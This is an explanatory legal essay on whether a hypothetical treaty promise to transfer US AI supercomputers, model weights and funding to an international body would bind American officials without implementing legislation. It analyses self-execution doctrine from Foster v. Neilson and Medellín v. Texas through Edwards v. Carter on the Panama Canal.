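# Would a treaty promise to transfer national AI assets bind domestic officials without a statute?

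## What would a promise to transfer AI assets involve, and when is a treaty domestic law?

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. Whether it also binds a state's officials, and the companies that operate there, depends on that state's constitution. In the United States, courts apply some treaty promises as law as soon as the treaty takes effect, but apply others only after Congress has passed a statute. A country may therefore owe its treaty partners something that none of its officials has the legal power to deliver.

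Proposals for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) face this old difficulty. Some researchers want governments to pool the computers that train advanced AI systems, or to put them under international supervision, and a treaty is the obvious way to promise that. Suppose a treaty had just come into force in which the United States promised to hand its AI supercomputers, and the systems of its leading AI companies, to an international body. The Secretary of Energy would still be running machines that Congress paid for, and the companies would still hold their systems under American property law. Whether the Secretary or the companies had to hand anything over would depend only on American law.

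### The assets and their owners

The bulkiest asset is computing power, or "compute", which consists of specialised chips that work together by the thousand in data centres. Another asset is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that an AI system acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights, the code and enough chips can run the system. Because weights are a file, "transfer" is ambiguous. A laboratory could give an international body a copy and keep its own, or it could surrender every copy, which would be a far greater loss. Staff are a third asset. A government can lend its own scientists to a joint project, but it cannot hand over a company's engineers.

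Most of the hardware belongs to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the private share of AI supercomputer performance at about 80% in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

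The companies that build the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that developers or outside investors part-own some data centres, and that others serve as collateral for loans. An order to hand over "OpenAI's compute" would therefore mostly affect companies other than OpenAI, and perhaps their lenders.

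The government's own clusters are small by comparison. Lux, which opened to scientific users at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in the autumn of 2026, has a little over 4,000 AI chips, as TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports. Its listed peak speed is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the usual measure of compute, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip). Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Lux is also not a purely public asset, because AMD, which supplied its chips, provided some of the funding, and half of the machine's annual hours are for sale. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a much larger planned system, Solstice, which is also a public-private partnership and would have 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

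### Two proposals that would need such powers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. The member states would begin by committing capital and promising to buy the next generation of leading chips before it is available. The partnership would use those chips to build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train a model on it. Members would then use the model through a central service, or the partnership would send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. If this pilot went well, private and national projects would merge into the joint one. Companies would still be allowed to compete, but they would face pressure because chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps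 eventually only to the partnership.

Governments would need land, permits, energy and a great deal of money for this. At the later stage, they would also need some legal means of steering private chip sales. They would not need to confiscate anything. Belfield calls nationalisation "very unlikely". Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expropriating them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He thinks Washington might rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which works chiefly by making companies fill government orders first. He also expects the US government to consult allies but keep the final say.

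A plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The obligations that bear on assets are these:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it into facilities declared to a new technical body. That body would have to approve any later movement of AI chips.
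- Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. For permitted runs above 10²², it would give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished one.
- The members of an executive council, at first the United States and China, would pay contributions on a scale that the council sets.
- The head of the technical body could change the size limits at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval, and each council member would have a veto.

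To keep these promises, the US government would need power to prohibit private research, to make companies move their property and to let foreign inspectors into their buildings. The chips would not change owners under the draft's article on consolidation, but in their commentary Scher and colleagues suggest the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment as a domestic legal means, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. They also cite the 1998 statute by which Congress carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 120-day deadline would be hard to meet unless Congress legislated before the agreement came into force.

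### The political position in late 2026

Governments are negotiating about AI, though on terms much less ambitious than a transfer of national AI assets. Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to found an intergovernmental AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

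Seventeen senators wrote to President Trump on 23 September, on the eve of his summit with President Xi Jinping of China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes the letter as a call for a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards. The senators wanted technical means of verifying the terms, but they did not ask for pooled chips or models. The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for further talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." On 29 September he ruled out any joint AI venture with China, saying it would give away American secrets, MyJoyOnline reported. Belfield's partnership would exclude China, so that refusal does not strictly apply to it, but a president so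 protective of the American lead might not welcome the partnership either.

Little has changed since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same month, Canada, Japan and several large AI companies joined a French-led declaration on sharing information and warning of serious incidents, but it is not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε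 τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay published on 3 December, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the two powers on the pace of AI development. He recommends a new international body to set standards.

A promise to transfer assets is therefore hypothetical and probably not imminent. The legal question is still worth settling in advance, because a government negotiating such a promise would need to know whether it could keep it.

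### A model clause

The clause below is hypothetical, and no government has proposed it. It would make a government hand over the contents of a whole laboratory, which neither published plan would do. Each of its four parts requires something different from domestic law.

> Each Party shall transfer to the Organization:
>
> (A) the computing clusters that its government owns;
>
> (B) the model weights and computing clusters of the frontier developers under its jurisdiction;
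>
> (C) an annual sum of money; and
>
> (D) such further computing capacity as the Council of the Organization decides.

"The Organization" is a hypothetical joint body of the member states, the Council is its governing organ, and "frontier developers" are the companies that build the most capable models. Under limb A, the government would give up machines it owns, such as Lux, subject to any rights that AMD and paying users have. Limb B covers private property. It has to include hardware that developers rent, because OpenAI and Anthropic run on almost nothing else, so it would affect cloud companies as well as laboratories. Limb C requires funding every year. Under limb D, nobody can know when the treaty is approved how much compute the Council will later demand, or from whom.

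### International force and domestic force

Once the treaty was in force, the United States would owe all four transfers to the other parties. Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties, would prevent it from using its own constitution or a reluctant Congress as an excuse for not delivering. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If it failed to deliver, the other parties could protest, demand reparation, perhaps suspend their own deliveries, or go to whatever tribunal the treaty provided, but none of those remedies would give anyone access to a data centre in Tennessee.

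If the promise had domestic force, an American judge could use it as a rule of decision in a case. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Since 1829, the Supreme Court has read the clause more narrowly than its wording suggests, so judges do not have to apply every treaty promise as law. Lawyers now sort treaty provisions into two kinds.

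A treaty provision is **self-executing** if courts can apply it as domestic law without a further statute. A **non-self-executing** provision is equally binding internationally, but courts will not apply it until Congress passes implementing legislation, a statute that gives officials the powers, duties and money to carry it out. Each provision is classified separately, so limb A might be self-executing while limb B is not. Courts classify a provision largely by the treaty's wording, as the Supreme Court did in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

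The United States also has three ways of entering into an international agreement, and they need very different votes.

| Route | How it works | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The President ratifies the agreement after the Senate consents | Two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend; none in the House of Representatives |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Congress authorises the agreement beforehand or approves it afterwards | A majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote hurdle first |
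| Sole executive agreement | The President makes the agreement on his own constitutional authority | None |

Under international law, all three are "treaties" and bind the country. The US Constitution uses the word only for the first, so American lawyers call the other two "agreements". The seventeen senators who wrote to Trump are about a quarter of the votes an Article II treaty would need in a full Senate, and their letter asked for far less than the model clause would require.

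Which route would suit AI assets best depends mostly on what a statute would have to contain. The choice of route does not by itself determine whether a promise is self-executing. Even if sixty-seven senators consented to the model clause, the Secretary of Energy might still lack authority to transfer any chips. That authority would then have to come from a statute, which the House of Representatives would vote on even though it had no vote on the treaty.

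## How do US courts decide whether a treaty works without a statute?

US judges start with the treaty's wording. The Supreme Court first distinguished self-executing from non-self-executing provisions in two nineteenth-century cases about Spanish land grants, and judges and scholars still base arguments on those cases.

### The Spanish land grants

In an 1819 treaty, Spain ceded Florida to the United States. Spanish officials had already granted land in the region to private owners, and the English text of Article 8 provided that grants made before 24 January 1818 "shall be ratified and confirmed to the persons in possession of the lands". Ten years later, in *Foster v. Neilson*, claimants who relied on such a grant asked the Supreme Court to recognise their title. Congress had not confirmed the grant, and existing statutes conflicted with their claim.

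Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that, because of the Supremacy Clause, an American court must give a treaty the same force as a statute whenever it "operates of itself", with no help from Congress. But when one of the parties "engages to perform a particular act", Congress must act before judges have a rule to apply. Marshall thought "shall be ratified and confirmed" was a promise of that kind, so the claimants lost. If the article had declared the grants "hereby confirmed", it would have taken effect on the titles directly and even repealed conflicting acts of Congress. Ramsey (2016), in *A Textual Approach to Treaty Non-Self-Execution*, writes that Marshall in effect read the article as "Congress shall confirm all land titles".

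The same article returned to the Court in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), this time with the equally authoritative Spanish text. In Spanish the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed", which describes a result rather than a promise. Marshall now held that the treaty confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", so the owners needed nothing from Congress. He also accepted that the English words could carry the same meaning. Vázquez (2016), in *Four Problems with the Draft Restatement’s Treatment of Treaty Self-Execution*, concludes from this reversal that a court should not find that a treaty requires legislation unless the text clearly calls for a future legislative act. Marshall had relied heavily on one verb in *Foster*, but negotiators seldom choose their verbs with American constitutional law in mind.

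The distinction had little effect in the Supreme Court for the next 175 years. According to Vázquez, the Court did not deny anyone relief on this ground again until 2008, except possibly in one 1913 case.

### Medellín v. Texas

The modern test comes from the death-penalty case of José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national who took part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required the police to tell him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, but they did not. He raised the violation only after a Texas court had sentenced him to death and his appeal had failed, and the state's courts held that he was too late.

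Mexico took Medellín's case and others to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the ICJ found that the United States had violated the convention and that 51 named Mexicans were entitled to "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, regardless of state rules on late claims. It left the United States to choose how to provide this. Medellín argued that the Supremacy Clause obliged Texas to comply, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in March 2008. In the opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, no justice doubted that the United States had an obligation under international law, but they disagreed about whether a Texas judge had to honour it before Congress had legislated.

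Medellín relied on three treaties. The first was an Optional Protocol to the consular convention, in which the United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, called it a "bare grant of jurisdiction", since a country can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey its rulings. The second was the Statute of the ICJ, under which only states can be parties to a case and a judgment binds only the parties, so Roberts concluded that it did not help an individual prisoner. The third was the UN Charter, in which Article 94 says each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party.

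Roberts read those words as a commitment to take future action through the political branches (Congress and the President). He pointed out that Article 94 does not use "shall" or "must", and he compared it with the article in *Foster*. He also relied on Article 94's second paragraph, which lets a state that has won its case complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If ICJ judgments bound American courts automatically, he wrote, "There would be nothing to veto", yet he found that the President and Senate had always regarded non-compliance as an option.

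Roberts added that the executive branch's reading of a treaty is "entitled to great weight", and he adopted the interpretation of Article 94 that its lawyers had proposed. President George W. Bush had nevertheless directed state courts to give effect to *Avena*, but the Court held that he could not do so on his own. If a later president regretted a transfer of AI assets, his lawyers could ask for a narrow reading of the clause, and judges would take the request seriously because of their deference to the executive branch on treaties.

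Roberts's most useful guidance for anyone drafting such a clause is that a president who wants a treaty to operate as domestic law can make sure it "contains language plainly providing for domestic enforceability", and the Senate can then consent to it in that form. Roberts wanted senators to be able to tell from the text what they were voting for. Letting judges decide case by case, he wrote, would be like "writing a blank check to the judiciary".

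Justice John Paul Stevens cast the sixth vote but did not join the opinion. He thought the case was closer than Roberts acknowledged and rejected any presumption against self-execution. He placed "undertakes to comply" between two clearer wordings. Under an annex to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States had not ratified, decisions of a seabed disputes chamber "shall be enforceable" in member states like the judgments of their own highest courts. In a 1951 plant protection convention, by contrast, governments "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it specifies. Stevens read the ambiguous phrase as leaving the political branches to choose whether and how to comply.

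Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He thought the majority was looking for wording about self-execution that treaties almost never contain. Britain always passes a statute before a treaty changes its domestic law, while the Netherlands incorporates many treaties directly. He argued that drafters working for both countries have no reason to specify how American courts should treat a clause, and might never agree if they tried. He listed 29 decisions in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, 12 of which had set aside state or territorial law. None of those provisions, he wrote, contained any language about self-execution. He also worried about the decision's effect on about 70 other treaties with similar clauses on ICJ judgments.

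In place of a search for explicit wording, Breyer proposed several practical questions, which he drew from the earlier cases:

- What is the subject matter? A promise not to go to war concerns the political branches, while rights to own property, conduct a business or recover damages are ordinary work for courts.
- Does the provision give individuals specific rights, with standards definite enough for judges to apply?
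- Would enforcement require a new cause of action (a legal basis for suing), raise a constitutional controversy or bring the courts into conflict with another branch?

Breyer thought all of these factors supported Medellín. The right to consular notification was precise and personal, judges routinely review criminal trials, and both the President's wishes and Congress's silence favoured enforcement. Roberts dismissed the approach as a "grab bag" of reasons that would make outcomes hard to predict.

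Limb A of the model clause would probably fail Breyer's test as well. It gives individuals no rights, and it concerns the transfer of strategic equipment that belongs to the government. Breyer included disputes over the "handling of nuclear material" among those that other branches might settle better. The disagreement between the two opinions therefore matters much more for commercial treaties than for a transfer of government supercomputers.

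### Four reasons for needing a statute

Lawyers use "non-self-executing" for several different problems. Vázquez separates four, each with its own consequences.

| Reason | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Under the Constitution, only a statute can do what the treaty purports to do | A treaty that itself makes conduct a crime, on the usual view | The provision has no force as domestic law, for judges or for officials |
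| The obligation is too vague for judges, or calls for policy choices | A promise to use best efforts to reach some goal | The provision is law, but courts leave it to the political branches |
| The treaty itself calls for legislation | The land-grant article, as Marshall read it in *Foster* | Existing rights and duties continue until Congress acts |
| The treaty gives private people no right to sue | A rule that a defendant can invoke but nobody can sue under | Courts may still apply the rule in a case that arises in some other way |

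A clause must avoid all these problems before a private party can sue under it. Suppose the United States promised to use its "best efforts" to give the joint body computing time. No judge could decide how much the government should spare from weapons research or climate modelling, even if all the negotiators had wanted judges to do so. A more exact promise would avoid that problem, but it might still involve a power that the Constitution reserves to Congress.

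Ramsey would use fewer categories. He considers a treaty provision unconstitutional if it takes over an exclusive power of Congress, though Congress can cure the defect by passing the necessary statute. He also groups vague promises with promises to legislate, because both require something judges have no power to do. As he says himself, this difference in labels makes little substantive difference.

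Both scholars object more seriously to Roberts's footnote defining a self-executing treaty as one with "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". That definition suggests that a non-self-executing treaty is not domestic law at all until Congress acts. But the Supremacy Clause refers to "all Treaties", and Ramsey argues that a valid treaty can be law even if it contains no rule that a court can apply. Some statutes also contain no such rule, such as those that direct an agency to write regulations. Whether a treaty is law matters to an official deciding whether to follow it when no judge will enforce it.

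It is also unclear which problem defeated Medellín. Vázquez thinks the best explanation is that the majority took "undertakes to comply" to mean "will try to comply", which would make the promise too discretionary for a court to enforce. He considers that a misreading. In a 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention, the ICJ held that the ordinary meaning of "undertake" is to accept an unqualified obligation. None of the briefs supporting Texas had argued for the weaker meaning, which first came up in a question from Justice Samuel Alito at the hearing. The opinion also supports another explanation, that the majority read Article 94 as obliging governments to pass laws requiring compliance. Vázquez finds little basis for that reading in the text either.

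### Whose intent counts

Roberts referred repeatedly to what the President and the Senate had intended. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, made that intent central to its Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of the law written mainly for courts. Under an April 2015 draft of the rule, then section 106 and now section 310, courts were to ask whether the President and the Senate had meant judges to enforce the provision directly. Courts were also to consider the treaty's terms and defer to anything the Senate had specified. According to Ramsey, Curtis Bradley, a law professor who helped to write the draft, had also defended *Medellín* on the basis of the treatymakers' intent.

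Vázquez objects that the President and Senate make treaties with other countries, and only what the countries agreed to can become supreme law. In an earlier Restatement draft, the argument was that treaties rarely deal with domestic implementation and each country handles it differently, so American intent must decide the matter for the United States. Vázquez accepts the premises but not the conclusion. British law requires legislation whatever British negotiators intended, so a country's freedom to choose its own rule does not show that the rule depends on intent. He thinks courts should ask, as Marshall did in *Foster*, whether the parties agreed on a provision that operates directly or on a promise to legislate. On this view, American intentions are good evidence of what the treaty means but do not settle it.

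Ramsey thinks that even the shared intent of all the parties is not decisive. In his view, a court should ask whether the agreed text contains a rule that judges can apply using judicial power. If it does, they must apply it, even if nobody thought about American courts during the negotiations. He also denies that a promise of future action always needs a statute. The peace treaty in *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) promised that British creditors "shall meet with no lawful Impediment" in recovering old debts. The promise concerned future conduct, but judges could keep it themselves by disregarding a Virginia law that obstructed a creditor, and the Supreme Court did so without an act of Congress. Ramsey therefore thinks the majority's point about "undertakes" is not enough by itself. He thinks *Medellín* depends mainly on the idea that the Security Council was the only remedy, and he is not sure the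 Court was right about that.

Sloss (2012), in *Executing Foster v. Neilson*, makes a more radical proposal. He argues that courts have been merging two questions. They should first interpret the treaty to determine what the United States must do, then look to the Constitution and statutes to determine which officials have the power or duty to do it. Treaties almost never answer the second question, he says, so judges who look there for an answer end up inventing a "fictitious intent".

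Sloss finds this method in *Ware*, where Justice James Iredell distinguished "executed" provisions, which need no further act, from "executory" ones, which do. Under Iredell's scheme, a country's constitution determines whether the legislature, the executive or the courts must carry out an executory promise. Congress debated the same subject in 1796 while considering how to carry out the Jay Treaty with Britain. Federalists and Republicans disagreed about when a treaty needed legislation, but both treated this as a question of constitutional law. Sloss finds virtually no support for the intent test before the American Law Institute published its Restatement (Second) in 1965.

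His method is attractive for the transfer of a federal supercomputer because foreign negotiators could agree that the United States must hand over the machine, but they would have no reason to know whether the Secretary of Energy has the authority to transfer it. Courts cannot adopt the method in full, however, because *Medellín* requires them to look for the answer in the treaty's language. Vázquez also argues that Marshall himself did not separate the two steps, since he held that legislation was necessary because of the kind of promise the treaty contained.

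### Whether there is a presumption

If most treaties don't address their domestic effect, the result will often depend on what courts assume without evidence. The 2015 Restatement draft concluded that the cases had established no presumption either way. Vázquez believes the cases support a presumption of self-execution. He argues that the Supremacy Clause was meant to free the United States from the British rule that every treaty needs a statute, and that the opposite presumption would bring back much of that rule. He also relies on *Percheman* and on the many cases where the Court enforced treaties without asking whether they were self-executing.

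*Medellín* supports both answers to whether a treaty must expressly provide for domestic effect. Roberts described non-self-executing treaties as those ratified "without provisions clearly according" them domestic effect, which implies that a treaty silent on the matter has none. Elsewhere in the opinion, he held that a president who unilaterally makes such a treaty binding on courts acts against the Senate's implied wishes. Vázquez points out that this second holding makes sense only if the treaty contains some positive sign that legislation was expected, because silence alone would not amount to a prohibition. Four of the nine justices, Stevens and the three dissenters, rejected a presumption against self-execution outright.

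Vázquez's presumption would be of limited use to the joint body because he applies it only to whether the treaty itself calls for legislation. A court could use it to help find that "shall transfer" operates directly, but not to make a vague promise precise or to give the President and Senate a power that belongs to Congress as a whole.

### Declarations by the Senate

When the Senate consents to a treaty, it sometimes declares that all or part of the treaty is non-self-executing. It did this with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty. Vázquez thinks the Covenant's ban on executing pregnant women is so specific that a court would certainly enforce it without the declaration. Courts have generally accepted such declarations. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court assumed that the one on the Covenant was effective, though it gave little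 reasoning and did not need to decide the point.

The objection is that under the Supremacy Clause, judges "shall be bound" by every treaty. Ramsey argues that a declaration cannot release them from that duty if the other countries never agreed to it, because it is then neither a statute nor part of the treaty. He accepts such a declaration only as evidence of what an unclear provision means. If the Senate wants Congress to control implementation, it can insist on a change to the text or attach a reservation, which does become part of the agreement. He adds that if a declaration is invalid and the Senate would not have consented without it, the consent itself may be defective.

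Bradley has defended declarations by comparing them with statutes, in which Congress can limit the legal effects of its own work. Vázquez replies that such a limit appears in the statute itself, whereas a declaration is outside the treaty. He nevertheless accepts declarations for a different reason. Suppose a treaty expressly required every country to give it direct effect in its courts. The United States could attach a reservation refusing to do so, which would at least prevent direct effect in US courts. He argues that it would be absurd if the same statement failed merely because the other countries had not cared about the issue. This argument is weaker for recent declarations, which the United States has not formally communicated to its treaty partners. It does not support declarations that a treaty *is* self-executing, which the Senate has also begun to make, because they add to a treaty's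 domestic effect instead of limiting it.

Supporters of an AI transfer should therefore prefer clear words in the treaty to a helpful statement from the Senate. Opponents could greatly weaken the treaty's domestic effect by adding one sentence to the resolution of consent declaring that the treaty is not self-executing. Ramsey's objection to such declarations has strong support in the constitutional text, but a lower court would be unlikely to disregard a kind of declaration that the Supreme Court has assumed to be valid.

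### Lower courts since Medellín

Two rulings by the federal appeals court in New York show how the test works in more ordinary cases. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), plaintiffs sued the UN and several of its officials for sex discrimination. The UN relied on a convention that gives it immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it waives that protection. The court held that the provision was self-executing, although the convention never uses that term, and dismissed the suit. The provision gave the judges a definite rule on a question they routinely decide, whether a lawsuit may proceed.

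In *Doe v. Holder* (2014), a Ghanaian drug smuggler who had helped American prosecutors tried to avoid removal to Ghana. He invoked a UN convention on organised crime, under which each country "shall take appropriate measures within its means" to give witnesses effective protection from retaliation. Judge Barrington Parker again wrote the opinion, this time holding that the provision was not self-executing. Under the convention, governments could decide which measures were appropriate and within their means, and they were expected to pass laws. Ramsey thinks both results were correct and that the court could have reached them from the text alone. Two cases from one court can't show how judges elsewhere decide, but they suggest that a treaty provision can still be self-executing after *Medellín* without explicit wording to that effect. They also show that "shall" does not make a provision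 self-executing when the rest of the sentence leaves the government a wide choice.

Vázquez finds that many lower courts decide for themselves whether a provision seems appropriate for judges to enforce, then attribute their answer to the treatymakers. Sloss reports that courts use the non-self-execution doctrine almost exclusively against private parties who invoke a treaty to restrain the government, and much less in disputes between private parties. The joint body would not be an ordinary private litigant, but its claim to federal supercomputers would also be against the government, so judges would probably examine it with the same caution.

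### Three wordings of limb A

The effect of wording is easiest to see if the rest of limb A stays the same. Suppose that the clause took one of these forms:

> Each Party **undertakes to transfer** to the Organization the computing clusters that its government owns.
>
> Each Party **shall transfer** to the Organization the computing clusters that its government owns.
>
> Title to the computing clusters that each Party's government owns **hereby vests** in the Organization on entry into force.

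Suppose also that the Senate consented without any declaration, that the Energy Department refused to give up Lux, its new cluster in Tennessee, and that the dispute was properly before a federal court.

If the treaty says "undertakes to transfer", the joint body would almost certainly lose. The Supreme Court has read "undertakes" as a promise of future political action, and senators who voted for the clause after 2008 would have known that. The body's lawyers could cite the ICJ's stronger definition of the verb. They might also try to repeat *Percheman* by producing an equally authentic text in another language. Breyer tried this in *Medellín* with the Spanish version of Article 94. He read its phrase *compromete a cumplir* as a present obligation to perform, but he did not persuade the majority.

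How a court would read "shall transfer", the verb in the model clause, is harder to predict. The clause contains "shall", a word that Roberts found missing from Article 94. But the article in *Foster* also contained "shall", and a clause requiring "each Party" to hand something over fits Marshall's description of a party that "engages to perform a particular act". Vázquez would answer that Marshall meant a legislative act, and that delivering a computer is not legislation. On Ramsey's approach, the court would have to ask whether it could apply the clause without making policy. As drafted, the clause gives no date or place of delivery and does not say what should happen to the rights of AMD and paying users in a machine like Lux. An annex listing each machine, with a delivery date and terms for existing users, would remove much of that uncertainty. Even then, most judges would probably see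 the transfer as a task for the political branches. Sloss would have them look to federal property law to find out which official could carry it out.

The wording "title hereby vests" gives the joint body its best case. It closely follows the wording that Marshall said would have changed the result in *Foster*, and in Iredell's terms it is executed rather than executory, because ownership changes without any further act. A judge could apply it to decide an ordinary dispute over who owns the machine. The Senate would also find it harder to neutralise. If the treaty itself requires ownership to pass immediately, a statement that ownership will not pass immediately in the United States changes what the parties agreed. On Vázquez's definitions, that statement would be a reservation, to which the other governments could object.

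This wording, however, covers only the clusters that the government owns on the day the treaty enters into force, so a machine bought a year later would need another provision. Ownership also would not give the joint body electricity, staff or access to a secure federal laboratory. Some governments might refuse the wording because their own law would not let a treaty transfer property without a statute. An American court might also distinguish *Percheman*, because the treaty in that case protected titles that private owners already claimed under Spanish grants, whereas Limb A would take property from the United States itself. The Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property, and the choice of verb does not affect whether the President and the Senate can also do so by treaty.

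## Which parts of a transfer could a treaty carry out by itself?

Some acts need a statute whatever the treaty's wording, because the Constitution gives Congress the exclusive power to perform them. If a treaty declared a billion dollars "hereby appropriated" to the joint body, the Treasury still could not pay it. Most lawyers think new taxes and new crimes also need a statute. But Congress's other powers are often concurrent with the treaty power, which means the President and the Senate can reach the same result by treaty. Congress regulates foreign trade, for example, yet many commercial treaties give foreign merchants rights in the United States without a statute.

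Limb A depends on whether Congress alone has the power to give away federal property. A federal appeals court answered that question in 1978 in a dispute about the Panama Canal.

### Limb A: the Panama Canal case

In September 1977, the United States and Panama signed a treaty to give Panama the canal and much of the American property around it. Under Article XIII, the United States "transfers, without charge" its "right, title and interest" in that property, in stages. The Panama Railroad would go to Panama when the treaty took effect, and the canal at the end of 1999. President Jimmy Carter asked only the Senate to approve the transfer.

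Sixty members of the House of Representatives sued President Carter. They argued that a treaty alone could not dispose of federal territory or other federal property, because the Property Clause in Article IV of the Constitution gives that power to "The Congress," which includes both houses. A district judge dismissed the suit because the members had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue. In *Edwards v. Carter* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did not decide that issue, partly because the Senate was about to vote on the treaty. It ruled on the constitutional question instead, holding by two votes to one that a self-executing treaty may dispose of federal property.

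The majority began with the text of the Property Clause, which says "The Congress shall have Power" without adding that nobody else has it. The list of powers in Article I, section 8 opens with the same words and includes foreign trade, which the House members accepted that treaties could regulate. The framers used stricter language when they wanted a power to be exclusive. For example, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and the Property Clause contains nothing similar.

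The judges then considered the Constitutional Convention of 1787. They found that the Property Clause grew out of a dispute over western lands that several states claimed, and was meant to settle the federal government's role there. Delegates separately discussed the danger of treaties that gave away territory. Elbridge Gerry worried that peace treaties would sacrifice "the extremities of the Continent", and Roger Sherman proposed requiring the legislature to approve any loss of territorial rights. The Convention instead required two thirds of the Senate for every treaty. Virginia's ratifying convention later proposed requiring three quarters of both houses for treaties ceding territory, but this also failed. The majority concluded that the framers had accepted the Senate's two-thirds vote as enough protection.

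The Supreme Court had never decided the point, but it had come close in cases about treaties with Native American nations. *Holden v. Joy* (1872) concerned land west of the Mississippi that the United States had granted to the Cherokee Nation by treaty. The Court remarked that, according to many authorities, a treaty can convey good title to federal land without an act of Congress, but it did not need to rely on that principle because Congress had repeatedly recognised the grant afterwards. *Jones v. Meehan* (1899) concerned 640 acres that an 1863 treaty had set aside for Moose Dung, a Chippewa chief. The Court held that the treaty had given him full ownership, and called it "well settled" that an individual could receive tribal land in this way without a statute. The D.C. Circuit found these cases persuasive, though not decisive.

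Past dealings with Panama supported both sides. A 1955 treaty transferred a landing pier and a few other sites directly. It made other transfers, including railway land in Panama City, "subject to the enactment of legislation by the Congress", and Congress passed the necessary act in 1957. The D.C. Circuit called this mixture a policy choice that the Constitution had not required, but the historical record did not establish that. *Disposal by Treaty of United States Property Rights in Panama*, a 1967 Library of Congress study, had found no explanation for the mixture in the public documents of the period. The negotiators may have believed that they needed Congress.

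### The dissent and the 1979 act

Judge George MacKinnon dissented. He accepted that the President and the Senate could promise the canal to Panama, but thought that only an act of Congress could transfer it. His best argument was that, since everyone agreed a treaty could not pay Panama $8 billion from the Treasury, it was unreasonable to let a treaty give Panama a canal worth $8 billion. He also noted that "The Congress shall have Power" introduces the power to declare war, which hardly anyone thinks a treaty can exercise. The majority answered that the war power has its own history.

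MacKinnon read the precedents more narrowly. He argued that the treaty with the Chippewa had mostly confirmed the chief's right to land that was already his, and that the boundary treaties with Spain and Britain had settled doubtful claims. He also argued that Congress had approved, either before or after, every transfer to Panama of property that was indisputably American. He included the landing pier, since the 1957 act authorised money to replace property lost under the treaty. The delegates to the Convention, he suggested, might have rejected extra safeguards because they thought the Property Clause already gave enough protection. Without that protection, two thirds of a bare quorum of the first Senate, or ten senators from as few as five states, could have given away federal land.

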